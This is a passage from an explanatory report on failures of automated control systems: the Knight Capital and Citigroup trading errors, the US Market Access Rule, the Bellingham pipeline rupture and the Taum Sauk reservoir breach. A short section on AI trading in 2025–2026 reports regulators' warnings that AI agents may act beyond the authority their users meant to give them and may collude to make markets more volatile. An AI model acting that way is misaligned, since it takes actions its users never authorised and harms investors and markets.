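A hard limit can also become less effective without anyone noticing. In March 2020, Citigroup raised the price movement that would suspend an order from 5% to 15% because markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic. Nobody reviewed the setting for the next two years, and on 2 May 2022 this control suspended only eight orders. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of the business changed a limit on the size of their quotes about 985 times without the approval that the firm's rules required. Most of these changes did not raise the limit, but a limit that traders can change themselves is not much stronger than a warning.

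An incident at Citigroup in May 2021 resembles Knight's more closely. The firm had switched off some checks in its router because another system already performed them. Because of a software fault, this also disabled the control against duplicate orders. A client's order in one stock then generated 1,066,493 child orders, at about 600 a second. The people monitoring the algorithm saw nothing wrong because their alerts would have come from the disabled control, and the exchange was the first to notice the problem.

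### Less skill, fewer errors or a hard limit

The harm formula multiplies exposure, error rate and severity, and their values in Knight's case depend on what counts as an action. If each of the 4 million trades was a wrong action, each cost about $115. If the wrong actions were the 212 mishandled customer orders, each cost about $2.2 million, and if the only error was the missed server, it cost $460 million. The total is the same each way, but an analyst who counted trades would see millions of small errors, although they all had one cause. Counting installations is more useful, because an installation was the last point at which a person could have prevented all of the errors.

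Citigroup's case is simpler. One wrong entry created an instruction to sell $444 billion, and the bank lost $48 million. Knight lost about ten times as much from an error that began with a file missing from one computer. The damage depended far more on the safeguards between the mistake and the market than on the size of the mistake.

Citigroup's loss was about 3.4% of the amount sold. Selling the whole $189 billion would have cost $6.5 billion at that rate, and probably more, because larger sales push prices down further. The protections that worked therefore saved a great deal of money.

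A less skilled execution system might well have done more harm at Citigroup. The algorithm was designed to sell slowly enough not to disturb the market, which gave the trader time to find the mistake. A cruder program that sent every order in full would have offered far more shares in the first minute, although exchanges would have refused some of the orders. One European exchange had rejected a Citigroup order in 2018 for exceeding its €20 million limit.

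The Knight router's most dangerous ability was its speed, which let it do damage before anyone could step in. A clerk who entered one order every ten seconds would have sent 270 in 45 minutes. Speed was also part of what made the router worth using, but Knight could have limited the rate or the total number of orders without making the router any worse at finding good prices. A check that compared the shares ordered with the shares traded would have required only arithmetic, not an understanding of markets.

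A lower error rate would have helped both firms, but less than it might seem. Suppose Knight's technicians missed one server in 1,000, and the firm updated all eight servers ten times a year. They would miss a server about once in 12 years. If a second technician caught nine out of ten such mistakes, the firm would miss one about once in 125 years. That check would be worth the few minutes it would take, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the 2012 incident.

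But the double-check would have prevented only that kind of mistake. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks accidentally kept using data from a weekend test when trading resumed on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by changing that system and adding an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only "the exact problem at hand" and not asking whether its controls would stop mistaken orders from other sources, such as the one that produced them ten months later.

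At Citigroup, traders make so many entries that some errors are likely even if accuracy improves. If a firm's traders made 500,000 entries a year and used the wrong box only once in 100,000, which would be very careful work, the firm would have five such errors a year. If the traders became ten times more careful, there would still be one every two years, and without a limit on an order's total value, that error could be of any size.

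A hard limit on output makes errors less severe without changing how often they occur. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a $2 million limit that stopped the router would have taken effect in roughly the first second. At the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would have lost about $140,000. This is a rough estimate, because orders already sent would have added to the position and trading was probably not steady. But even a limit a hundred times higher would have saved Knight more than $400 million.

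New York's $4 billion limit had to leave room for the largest legitimate baskets. It was nearly 70 times the sale the London trader intended, so it would not have stopped an entry 50 times the intended size. A tighter limit stops more mistakes but also more genuine orders, and blocking an order can be harmful too. The London trader was selling to reduce the firm's risk from a client's trade, so the firm would have kept that risk until somebody entered the right order. With $58 million at stake for a few minutes, blocking the order was clearly better than selling by mistake. The choice is harder when a firm has to sell quickly in a falling market.

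### The US Market Access Rule

When Knight's router failed, US law already required the kind of limit the firm was missing. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers who can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading venue, and it covers both their own trading and their customers'. The rule ended what the industry called "naked" access, in which some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks.

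In the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, the regulator worked through an example. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people need two minutes to detect the problem, then

1,000 orders × 120 seconds × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

Shortening the delay is the only way to reduce this sum without making the program slower or better, but people cannot eliminate the delay. The rule therefore requires brokers to have controls that act before an order reaches the market. These controls must be "reasonably designed" to stop orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that appear to be mistaken because their price or size is out of bounds or because they duplicate others.

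The SEC wrote that the dangers of market access include computer malfunctions, human error and malicious acts. The capital limit applies to the total whatever caused the orders, so it would have applied equally to Knight's old code and to a mistyped basket like Citigroup's. It also stays valid when the firm changes its software, unlike a test of a particular program. The requirement to catch mistaken orders is weaker in this respect, because somebody has to decide in advance what counts as a mistake. Each of Knight's child orders might have passed a check on price and size, and only a count of duplicates would have revealed them.

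The rule also requires the limits to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with narrow exceptions, so a customer whose program might malfunction cannot set the limits on it. Every year, the broker must review the controls and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

None of this protected Knight, although most of the rule had applied to it for over a year. Knight's staff had assessed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied. However, the staff had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's 2012 certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, not that its controls complied, and the chief executive did not notice the difference. Knight paid $12 million in the first case that the SEC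 (2013) brought under the rule. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

Britain similarly requires firms that trade by algorithm to set limits on the price, value and volume of orders before they go out, and to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Citigroup was subject to these rules when its error occurred. The two British regulators fined it a total of about £62 million. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) describes this as the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The authority had told the firm repeatedly since 2018 that its controls were inadequate. Both cases suggest that, besides having the limits the law requires, firms need to test whether those limits stop an order.

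### AI trading systems in 2025 and 2026

No publicly reported error by an AI trading system in 2025 or 2026 appears to have come close to Knight's or Citigroup's losses. The nearest equivalent was a small incident in February 2026 involving Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot built by an OpenAI employee. The bot tried to send a small donation to a stranger who had asked for money on social media, but sent its entire holding of one cryptocurrency token instead. Le (2026), in *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User*, attributes the transfer to a decimal error and reports that the recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for about $50,000, because there were few buyers. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, points out that such transfers are irreversible.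 A fixed maximum per transfer would have limited the loss, however badly the bot misread the request.

An error in the same month at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service run by automatic programs, was more like Knight's. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had helped write faulty code for the part that supplies prices. The code valued one token far too low, which triggered automatic sales of the assets that borrowers had pledged, with a loss of $1.78 million. The AI did no trading itself, but it helped introduce a mistake that an ordinary program then acted on, much as Knight's router acted on an installation error.

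People still make the larger mistakes. The South Korean exchange Bithumb meant to give customers 620,000 won, about $426, in a promotion but credited them with 620,000 bitcoins. The Insurance Journal's *South Korea Crypto Exchange Bithumb Says System Flaws Led to $40 Billion* (2026) reports that this was about 15 times as many bitcoins as the exchange held. Bithumb was supposed to check payments against its actual holdings, but the check failed, and its record of those holdings was about a day behind. The price of bitcoin fell by 17%. Bithumb confused units, as Citigroup had, and a working limit on the total would have stopped both errors.

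The lack of a large AI loss may reflect how little money AI agents have controlled so far, and that amount is growing. In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance opened its accounts to agents such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss* (2026), the service has no built-in loss limits and relies on users to set limits on the accounts they give the agents. The Market Access Rule instead makes the broker responsible for limits, but it covers securities, so many cryptocurrency trades fall outside it.

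Regulators have begun to look at the gap. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, keeps a chapter on the Market Access Rule in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) and adds a section on generative AI. According to Fortune (2026), the report warns that agents may act beyond the authority their users meant to give them. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reports that the US derivatives regulator was due to discuss publicly in October 2026 whether and how its rules apply to trades by autonomous agents. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed such agents in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to central bankers. According to a report carried by Euronext, she called it unrealistic to rely on a human to approve every action. The Bank is considering switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole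 market if AI models go wrong.

Limits on output do much less to stop AI traders that cause harm by trading well. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a similar concern from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, that autonomous agents might collude and make markets more volatile. Every order in such a scheme could be the right size, at a sensible price and within the firm's capital limit, and a lower error rate might make the harm worse.

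## Pipeline control rooms: thirteen accidents and the Bellingham rupture

Unlike Knight's router and Citigroup's algorithm, which sent orders nobody wanted, pipeline control systems have more often done harm by failing to show that fuel was escaping or failing to carry out a command. Controllers, the people who run a pipeline through its SCADA system, learn of a leak only from the readings and alarms on their screens or from a phone call by somebody near the pipe.

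The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its study *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2005) reviews the 13 hazardous liquid pipeline accidents that the agency investigated between April 1992 and October 2004. In ten of them, some aspect of the SCADA system made the accident more severe. Pipes usually break for other reasons, such as corrosion or careless digging, and the control system then affects how much liquid escapes.

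The NTSB began the study because controllers kept missing leaks after signs of them had appeared on their screens. It surveyed pipeline control centres (87% replied), visited 12 companies and interviewed 69 people. The main problem it found was the delay between a controller recognising a leak and starting to limit it. The evidence of a leak is often ambiguous, so controllers call in other people to help them decide. In several of the accidents, though, much of the delay came before anyone had recognised the leak.

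### Fast detection and slow response

The delay matters because a broken pipeline loses most per minute at the start. The National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024), a review by the body that advises the US government on science, divides a rupture into three phases. Until the company recognises the leak, the pumps keep running and the outflow tends to be at its highest. It starts to fall while the controller stops the pumps and closes the valves on either side of the break. The section between the closed valves then drains. Roughly,

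volume spilled = outflow while pumping × time until shutdown + what drains afterwards

Some companies use software that compares the volume entering a pipeline with the volume leaving it. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), the letter that passed the study's findings to the pipeline regulator, shows that quick detection does not guarantee a quick response. At Winchester, Kentucky, in 2000, the software detected the leak within a minute, but the controllers did not shut the line down until two hours after the first alarm. At Gramercy, Louisiana, in 1996, detection took three minutes. The alarm appeared between two others, 11 seconds after the first and four seconds before the second, and the controller misinterpreted it without reading its full text. An hour later the same kind of alarm appeared alone, and the controller acted on it.

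The Gramercy company's system had been producing 150 to 200 leak alarms a day. If such a pipeline had one real leak in ten years, only about one alarm in 600,000 would be genuine. A controller who dismissed every alarm would almost always be right but would miss the real leak. Designers set the threshold low so that almost every real leak triggers an alarm. This also produces more false alarms, which make controllers more likely to miss a real leak. At Kingman, Kansas, a controller saw an alarm for rapidly changing pressure and waited for the pressure to return to normal, as it had in the past.

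After the accident, the Gramercy company cut its leak alarms to 60 a day. This gives controllers more time for each alarm but hardly more reason to believe it, since on the same assumption only about one in 220,000 would be genuine. Ranking alarms by urgency may help more, but over a quarter of the companies in the survey did not rank them. The survey also found that 26 of 78 control centres had no plan for reviewing their alarms.

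The NTSB also found cluttered screens, text that barely stood out from its background, and colours that colour-blind controllers could not tell apart. One company displayed the volume entering each section together with the volume leaving it, which let its controllers identify leaks quickly. At Chalk Point, Maryland, the designers had not provided for monitoring the pipeline during cleaning, so the controllers had no SCADA readings when it leaked.

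### Bellingham, 10 June 1999

At Bellingham, Washington, the SCADA system contributed to both the rupture and the delay that followed. The NTSB's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002) traces the accident back to 1994, when a contractor expanding a water treatment plant damaged a 16-inch gasoline pipeline with excavating machinery. One gouge removed about a fifth of the thickness of the pipe wall. In 1996 and 1997, inspection tools that travel inside the pipe detected signs of damage that had not been there in 1991. The owner, Olympic Pipe Line Company, planned to dig up the pipe and examine it, but the ground was too wet, and the company later decided that digging was unnecessary.

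In December 1998 Olympic opened a storage terminal called Bayview, about 23 miles downstream of the damaged section. The terminal's equipment could withstand 740 pounds per square inch (psi), much less than the pipeline could, so it had three layers of protection. A control valve throttled the incoming flow, a relief valve was supposed to divert excess gasoline to a tank, and a block valve would shut off the terminal if the pressure inside reached 700 psi.

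The relief valve arrived from the manufacturer set to open at 100 psi. Olympic's staff replaced its spring, not realizing the new one was identical, and tightened the adjusting screw until the setting was 700 psi. This compressed the spring so far that the valve could no longer open reliably. A mechanic tested the valve several times and it passed, but the tests covered only the small pilot valve that triggers the main one. When the NTSB later tested the whole assembly, it stayed shut at nearly 800 psi.

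In the six months before the accident, the block valve closed 41 times. Because the valve was working as designed, Olympic did not treat these closures as abnormal. But the valve was the last layer of protection, and if it closed that often, the earlier layers were probably not working. Each closure protected the terminal but trapped moving gasoline behind the valve, which raised the pressure in the pipeline upstream. The pressure there exceeded 1,000 psi 13 times and once reached 1,339 psi. Each time, the controllers kept it below the level that later burst the pipe.

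On 10 June they could not, because the SCADA system stopped responding.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 3:00 p.m. | A controller temporarily working as system administrator starts adding records to the database of the live SCADA system |
| 3:10 | Error messages appear, and the administrator leaves without telling the other controllers |
| 3:19 | SCADA fails to carry out a command to start a pump that would have relieved the pressure |
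| 3:28 | Bayview's block valve closes, pressure behind it jumps from 215 to 1,494 psi, and the pipe bursts |
| 4:11 to 4:17 | The controller reopens the valve and restarts two pumps |
| 4:24 | A driver phones the emergency services about a smell |
| 4:29 | The leak detection software issues an alert |
| 4:31 | The controller starts another pump |
| 4:32 to 4:34 | The controller closes valves on either side of the break |
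| 5:02 | The gasoline ignites |

SCADA normally collected readings about every three seconds. At 3:19 the interval grew to 30 seconds, and two minutes later to more than 400 seconds. The controller phoned an electrician at one pumping station to have a pump shut down by hand, but the station where the extra pump was needed had no staff. Olympic had a second SCADA computer as a backup, but it automatically copied every change made to the first computer's database, including the new records, so a faulty record would reach both machines.

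The leak detection software ran on a third computer, but it depended on SCADA for its readings and needed at least 15 minutes of them as a baseline. The NTSB's 2005 letter lists Bellingham among the accidents in which such software detected a spill quickly, in 13 minutes, but that time is measured from the restart of the pumps. The software detected the spill 61 minutes after the rupture, when the driver had already smelled the gasoline.

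Neither Olympic nor its software supplier could reproduce the fault, so the NTSB concluded only that the database work had probably caused it. The system's logs had recorded no problem completing its tasks. The pressure built up because the controller redirected the flow to another terminal. The NTSB thought that if the administrator had told the controllers about the errors at 3:10, the controller might have acted differently before then and changed the outcome.

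The controller had a supervisor's approval for the restart, and none of the readily available information pointed to a rupture. The controllers probably could not access the record of the sudden rise and fall in pressure until about 4:04, when the administrator restarted the backup computer, and Olympic had not finished the screens that would have displayed Bayview's pressures. The controller asked the electrician for a pressure reading and replied that it sounded "about right". Because of a criminal investigation, neither the controller nor the supervisor would talk to the NTSB, so nobody outside the company knows what else they checked.

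Olympic estimated that the restart released 1,890 of the 5,638 barrels lost, about a third, or roughly 5,000 gallons for each minute of pumping. The fire spread along a mile and a half of creek. Two ten-year-old boys died of their burns the next day, and an 18-year-old overcome by fumes drowned in the creek.

The NTSB could not readily quantify how much the extra gasoline added to the fire. The lost time may have mattered more. The gasoline ignited about an hour and a half after the rupture, but emergency services had only the last 38 minutes to find the source and clear the area.

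The SCADA system stopped reporting and responding, and people then made decisions without the information they needed. An error rate would barely reflect this, because the system issued no wrong command and, unlike the one that later failed at the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri, did not pump on false data. Engineers call a fault that gives no clear sign a silent failure. Its severity depends heavily on how long it lasts, so a cruder system that stopped with a loud alarm at 3:10 might have done less harm.

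### The controller as a protection layer

Bainbridge (1983) made the same recommendation in *Ironies of Automation*, that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She was a psychologist at University College London, writing about factories and aircraft in which a machine does the routine work and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance and leave the unusual ones to the person. The unusual tasks need more skill than average, but the person gets little practice, and manual skill and knowledge of the process fade without use.

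Experiments had also found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. People need time to understand the state of a process before they can take it over. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for this in an emergency. An automatic system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

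In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Strauch, formerly of the NTSB, thought these problems remained unsolved more than three decades later. The paper cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automatic one.

Pipeline controllers' training fits Bainbridge's account well. They learned mainly on the job, so they became very good at daily operations, but a trainee might never see a leak. The NTSB noted problems with training, selection or qualification in six of the SCADA-related accidents. Only 23 of 91 control centres had a simulator, although trainers who used one found it invaluable for teaching people to recognise leaks.

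Faded skills explain the Bellingham accident less well. The controller had 16 years of experience and had received the second-highest rating in the latest appraisal. The controllers at Olympic also ran the pipeline themselves through SCADA, so their skills had not faded from watching a machine do it. They had often dealt with block valve closures, but in every earlier case the pipe had stayed intact and the restart had gone well. Bainbridge expected frequent alarms to give operators useful experience. Gramercy and Bellingham suggest that this experience can mislead operators if the alarms are almost never real, because they get better at handling the harmless case.

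As a protection layer against high pressure, the controllers had succeeded 41 times out of 41. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7% even under constant conditions, and here the conditions changed. The controllers worked through the same SCADA system whose faults they were supposed to make up for, so one failure disabled both the system and the controllers. The one-in-ten failure rate that Tantawy and colleagues assumed for staff applies only if the staff have instruments and switches that still work when the main system does not.

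People also get tired. Eleven of the 12 companies the NTSB visited used rotating 12-hour shifts. The controller on duty during an accident at Fork Shoals, South Carolina, had just changed from days to nights and had been awake for 17 hours.

If an AI system runs the pumps and a controller only supervises it, Bainbridge's argument applies more fully than it did at Bellingham, because the controller no longer gets even the daily practice of running them. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her argument to training, procedures and design, which can also make a problem worse. That includes the obvious responses here, more training and better alarms. At Gramercy, the company had added alarms to reveal leaks, but there were so many that they helped to hide one.

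### What regulators changed

US regulators slowly acted on much of this. The Research and Special Programs Administration, which then oversaw pipelines, issued an advisory bulletin, *Potential Service Interruptions in Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition Systems*. It told companies to check that their SCADA systems had enough capacity for abnormal conditions and that modifications did not slow them down. After Bellingham, a federal rule required companies to schedule the repair of any dent on the top of a pipe within 60 days, and Washington State required them to be able to locate a leak of 8% of maximum flow within 15 minutes.

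Hart Energy's *Managing SCADA Alarms* reports that a 2006 pipeline safety act referred to carrying out the recommendations of the NTSB's study. In 2009 the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the successor to the earlier regulator, issued a rule, *Pipeline Safety Control Room Management/Human Factors*. It requires companies to define controllers' responsibilities, train controllers, prevent fatigue and manage alarms. Companies must also consider the control room when they change equipment, and check after an accident whether the control room's actions contributed. Olympic had opened its Bayview terminal without formal training for controllers, and their operations manual did not cover the terminal.

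It is hard to tell whether the rules reduced harm. The National Academies review describes a December 2003 rule that requires gas pipeline companies to inspect their pipes and manage their condition. In built-up areas, companies reported about seven incidents a year from 1993 to 2004 and about 13 a year from 2004 to 2022, although the length of pipeline there stayed roughly constant after 2004. This does not show that the rule failed, because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without it. Rare disasters also dominate the averages. One explosion at San Bruno, California, in 2010 accounts for $899 million of the $1,019 million that gas incidents in populated and other high-consequence areas cost between 2010 and 2022.

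The review examines valves that can isolate a rupture quickly, which the NTSB has recommended making mandatory. These valves shorten the second phase of a spill, but a remotely controlled one stays open until someone decides to close it. In a 2024 safety alert, the NTSB still cited a rupture that the company did not discover or address for over 17 hours.

### What the accident records leave out

Ten out of 13 is not a failure rate for SCADA, because the NTSB did not count the hours in which SCADA systems worked, or the spills that controllers used them to prevent or cut short. It also investigated only about one spill a year, while the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US transport department, cites 1,401 reports of liquid spills between 1988 and 1994, or about 200 a year. The NTSB tends to choose serious accidents, and a slow response can make an accident serious.

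The figures on leak detection have a similar gap. Of 28 pipeline systems with leaks of more than 50,000 gallons, 16 had detection software, which detected the leak first in only six cases. But the sample leaves out any leak that software detected early enough to keep below 50,000 gallons. In the survey, 58.5% of companies had leak detection in their SCADA systems, close to the 57% among the systems with large leaks. This is weak evidence that the software does not prevent large leaks, because the survey counted companies, not miles of pipe, and bigger companies may have both more pipe and more software. Members of the public or other outsiders first noticed two of the 16 leaks on pipelines with software and five of the 12 on pipelines without it, which suggests some benefit, though from very few cases.

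Even when accidents are recorded, the records can omit important facts. After the NTSB recommended limits on controllers' working hours, the regulator searched its accident database, which contained no information on controllers' work schedules, and stated that fatigue was not a factor in pipeline accidents.

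## The Taum Sauk reservoir: automatic pumping on a wrong level reading

On the night of 13 December 2005, pumps at the Taum Sauk power plant in Missouri were filling a reservoir on top of a mountain. The plant kept receiving water level readings, unlike the controllers at Bellingham, who had almost none when the pipe burst. But by morning the readings were about four feet too low, and the pumps overfilled the reservoir. Water ran over its wall, and the dam collapsed.

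Taum Sauk stores energy by pumping water up to a reservoir at night, when there is spare electricity, and letting it run back down by day to generate power. The same two machines do the pumping and the generating. The upper reservoir covers 55 acres inside a ring of piled rock more than a mile around, with a ten-foot concrete wall on top. No river flows into it, and its designers did not include a spillway to carry excess water away safely. *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydroelectric plants, explains that the designers relied on automatic controls to shut off the pumps. A programmable logic controller (PLC) compared the water level with preset limits and stopped first one pump and then the other. Operators at another plant ran the machines remotely, and Taum Sauk had no staff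 on duty at night.

The reservoir wall had sunk unevenly since 1963, so its lowest point was a foot or more below some other parts. Until 2004 the plant normally stopped pumping about two feet below that point. The gauge staff used to check the level had sunk about a foot along with the wall. In 2004 the owner, a subsidiary of the utility company Ameren, replaced the gauge with accurate markings but kept the same nominal limit, so the reservoir filled a foot higher, apparently without anyone intending it. The new level sensors could be wrong by 0.58 feet even when working properly, more than half the remaining margin.

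### How the sensors came loose

Ameren had replaced the instruments while lining the reservoir with plastic sheet to stop leaks. Three pressure sensors near the bottom measured the weight of the water above them, and the PLC calculated the level from their average. To avoid making holes in the new liner, the engineers tied the sensors' plastic pipe to two steel cables, fixed only at the top and bottom of the slope, instead of bolting it to the dam. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), three independent engineers appointed by FERC, conclude in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* that the flow from the pumps pushed the pipe sideways.

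The sensors hung inside the pipe on cables of fixed length. When the pipe bowed sideways, the path from the top of the wall to the bottom of the slope became longer, so the sensors moved up the slope. They then had less water above them, and the PLC calculated a level that was too low. On a slope as steep as this one, the error is roughly

rise of the sensors = 0.61 × 8 × bow² / (3 × length of the bowed section)

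FERC's geometric calculation gives similar figures. Over a 100-foot section of pipe, a 5-foot bow raises the sensors by 0.44 feet and a 15-foot bow raises them by 3.63 feet, so tripling the bow increases the error about eightfold. All three sensors were in the same pipe and rose together, so comparing their readings could not reveal this common cause failure.

### The backup probes

The second protection layer used two metal probes, hung near the top of the reservoir, instead of the pressure sensors. Water touching a probe completed an electrical circuit. In the original design, the probes were 1.0 and 0.8 feet below the lowest point of the wall, and either could stop the pumps.

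The probes caused some false shutdowns, which staff blamed on waves. In December 2004 a contractor added a delay, so that a probe had to stay wet for 60 seconds to trigger a shutdown. In February 2005 the contractor changed the program so that both probes had to be wet. The contractor was later unsure why, but suggested it was to match a change to the low-level probes. Somebody also raised the probes, but investigators could not establish who, or when the probes reached their final height. By the end of September they were 0.4 and 0.7 feet above the lowest point of the wall, so water would run over the wall before it reached either probe.

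The mistake was hard to see from where the probes hung, because the wall there was a foot higher than at its lowest point. Both probes were inches below the top of the wall beside them, but Hendron and colleagues point out that 33 sections elsewhere were lower than the upper probe.

A mistyped name in another program change, in September 2005, disconnected one of the two pumps from the probes. FERC found that the plant had no formal procedure for approving, recording or testing such changes. Whoever made a change decided how much to test it.

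### Eleven weeks of warnings

On 25 September 2005, winds from the remains of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the reservoir wall. An internal email compared the overflow to Niagara Falls. Staff started the generators to lower the water, and later repaired the damage with 79 tons of gravel. On 27 September the superintendent saw water within four inches of the top of a low stretch of wall, although the instruments showed it a foot below. A colleague excluded the readings from one sensor that disagreed with the other two, and added 0.4 feet to the average of those two.

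In early October staff found the pipe bent and understood that this made the readings too low. On 7 October they lowered the pumping limit by two feet, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", in the words of an internal email. The new limit was three feet below the lowest point of the walls, so the readings could be up to three feet too low before the reservoir overflowed. That margin was ample for the error caused by the bow of about five feet that the superintendent had noticed, but the pipe was still loose.

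The error also changed from hour to hour, so no fixed correction could have allowed for it. FERC's figures imply that the readings were about four feet too low on the morning of 13 December, one foot too low that evening and four feet too low again by the next morning. The pipe probably straightened when water flowed out to generate power and bowed again during pumping.

Another email of 7 October nearly exposed the fault in the backup. Its writer noted that the lower probe was seven inches below the top of the wall, so it should have detected water four inches below the top on 27 September. But these distances were measured from two parts of the wall that differed in height by about a foot. The writer offered to lower the probes but thought their height had been chosen to avoid shutdowns caused by waves, and the probes stayed where they were.

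Ameren had the materials for a repair by 23 November but could not get a diver, and put the work off until spring. In the meantime, staff checked the level by eye once a week. Ameren said afterwards that it had not told FERC about the September waves because it did not think it had to.

Lower water also meant less electricity to sell. The Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse* describes a police report in which the superintendent described feeling pressure from superiors after lowering the limit. Lowering the limit by another two feet would have prevented the overflow on 14 December. That much water would generate roughly 85 megawatt-hours, worth only about $4,000 a day at an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, before subtracting the cost of pumping.

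### The night of 13 December

The first pump started at 10:33 p.m. and the second at 11:13. At about 11:20 the level reading fell by 1.5 feet in one minute although both pumps were running, possibly because several of the pipe's fastenings gave way at once. Shortly after 4:39 a.m. the controls stopped one pump, as programmed. FERC estimates that water reached the lowest point of the wall at about 4:55, while Hendron and colleagues estimate 5:07. At 5:15 an operator at the distant control centre stopped the other pump by hand, following an instruction to stop just short of the automatic limit.

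| Water level, limit or instrument | Feet above (+) or below (−) the lowest point of the wall |
|---|---|
| Top of the wall where the probes hung | +1.0 |
| Highest water level on 14 December (estimate) | +0.7 |
| Upper backup probe on 14 December | +0.7 |
| Lower backup probe on 14 December | +0.4 |
| Upper backup probe in the original design | −0.8 |
| Lower backup probe in the original design | −1.0 |
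| Pumping limit before 7 October | −1.0 |
| Pumping limit from 7 October | −3.0 |
| Level reading when the last pump stopped | −3.3 |

The lower probe probably got wet, but the program also needed a signal from the upper one, which recorded no contact with water. If a signal from either probe had been enough, the pump would have stopped roughly seven minutes after the overflow began, which might not have been soon enough to save the dam. The height of the probes mattered most, because at their original heights both would have been under water and, even with the delay, would have stopped the pump about ten minutes before any water went over.

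Water falling from the ten-foot wall washed away the loose rock behind it. The failure began 10 to 13 minutes after the overflow started, according to Ameren's summary of a report it commissioned from the engineers Rizzo Associates. The outflow peaked at about 273,000 cubic feet per second, nine times the peak in the plant's emergency plan. The reservoir lost about 1.4 billion gallons in 25 minutes.

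The flood destroyed a state park superintendent's house with the family inside and swept them up to a quarter of a mile. All five were injured. The three children, the youngest seven months old, were hospitalized in critical condition but recovered. Emergency services first heard of the flood at 5:41, when a driver called to report water on the highway. Ameren had planned its annual emergency drill for that day, and the dispatcher asked whether the call was part of it.

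Nobody died, partly because the park's campground was almost empty in December. The lower reservoir was also nearly empty, because the plant had just pumped its water up the mountain, so it could hold most of the flood. The same error on a summer night could have done far more harm.

Under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2006), Ameren paid a $10 million penalty and another $5 million for improvements around the plant. FERC's largest earlier fine was $500,000, according to ENN's *Ameren to Pay Largest Fine in FERC History for Missouri Reservoir Collapse*. FERC's enforcement staff alleged that Ameren had failed to report the warnings, and had raised and reprogrammed the probes without permission. Ameren neither admitted nor denied this. It later agreed to a settlement with the state of Missouri worth up to $177.35 million.

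### Correct commands and a missing stop

The automatic controls responded correctly to the readings they received. They stopped the first pump at the programmed reading, and the operator, relying on the same reading, stopped the second slightly before its limit. An auditor who compared the commands with the readings would have found an error rate of zero. Only a comparison with the actual water level would have revealed that the readings were wrong. A controller that ran the second pump until its limit would have done slightly worse than the operator, because it would have pumped for about five more minutes.

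The reservoir needed a stop that did not depend on the pressure sensors. The probes met that condition, and each was connected to a different PLC, but the two protection layers still failed for related reasons. Ameren had replaced both in the same project and installed both beside the same high stretch of wall. According to Hendron and colleagues, the people who set the limits did not know the height of the wall's lowest point to within a foot, which affected both layers. Staff and contractors could also change either layer without an independent check. A beta factor for similar components would not have accounted for these links, because pressure sensors and metal probes are very different devices.

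A spillway would have been even more independent, since it needs no sensor, program or electricity. Hendron and colleagues conclude that one large enough for the flow of both pumps would have prevented the failure. The faulty reading would then only have wasted some water and electricity. Hendron and colleagues also mention Cabin Creek, a similar reservoir in Colorado without a spillway, whose pumps once overfilled it. Its dam survived, probably because its builders had used cleaner, well-compacted rock and a gentler slope.

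The settlement created the post of chief dam safety engineer. The engineer must approve changes to control systems and can order a plant to stop generating. This makes it harder to weaken a backup to avoid false shutdowns.

### What a more capable controller could have noticed

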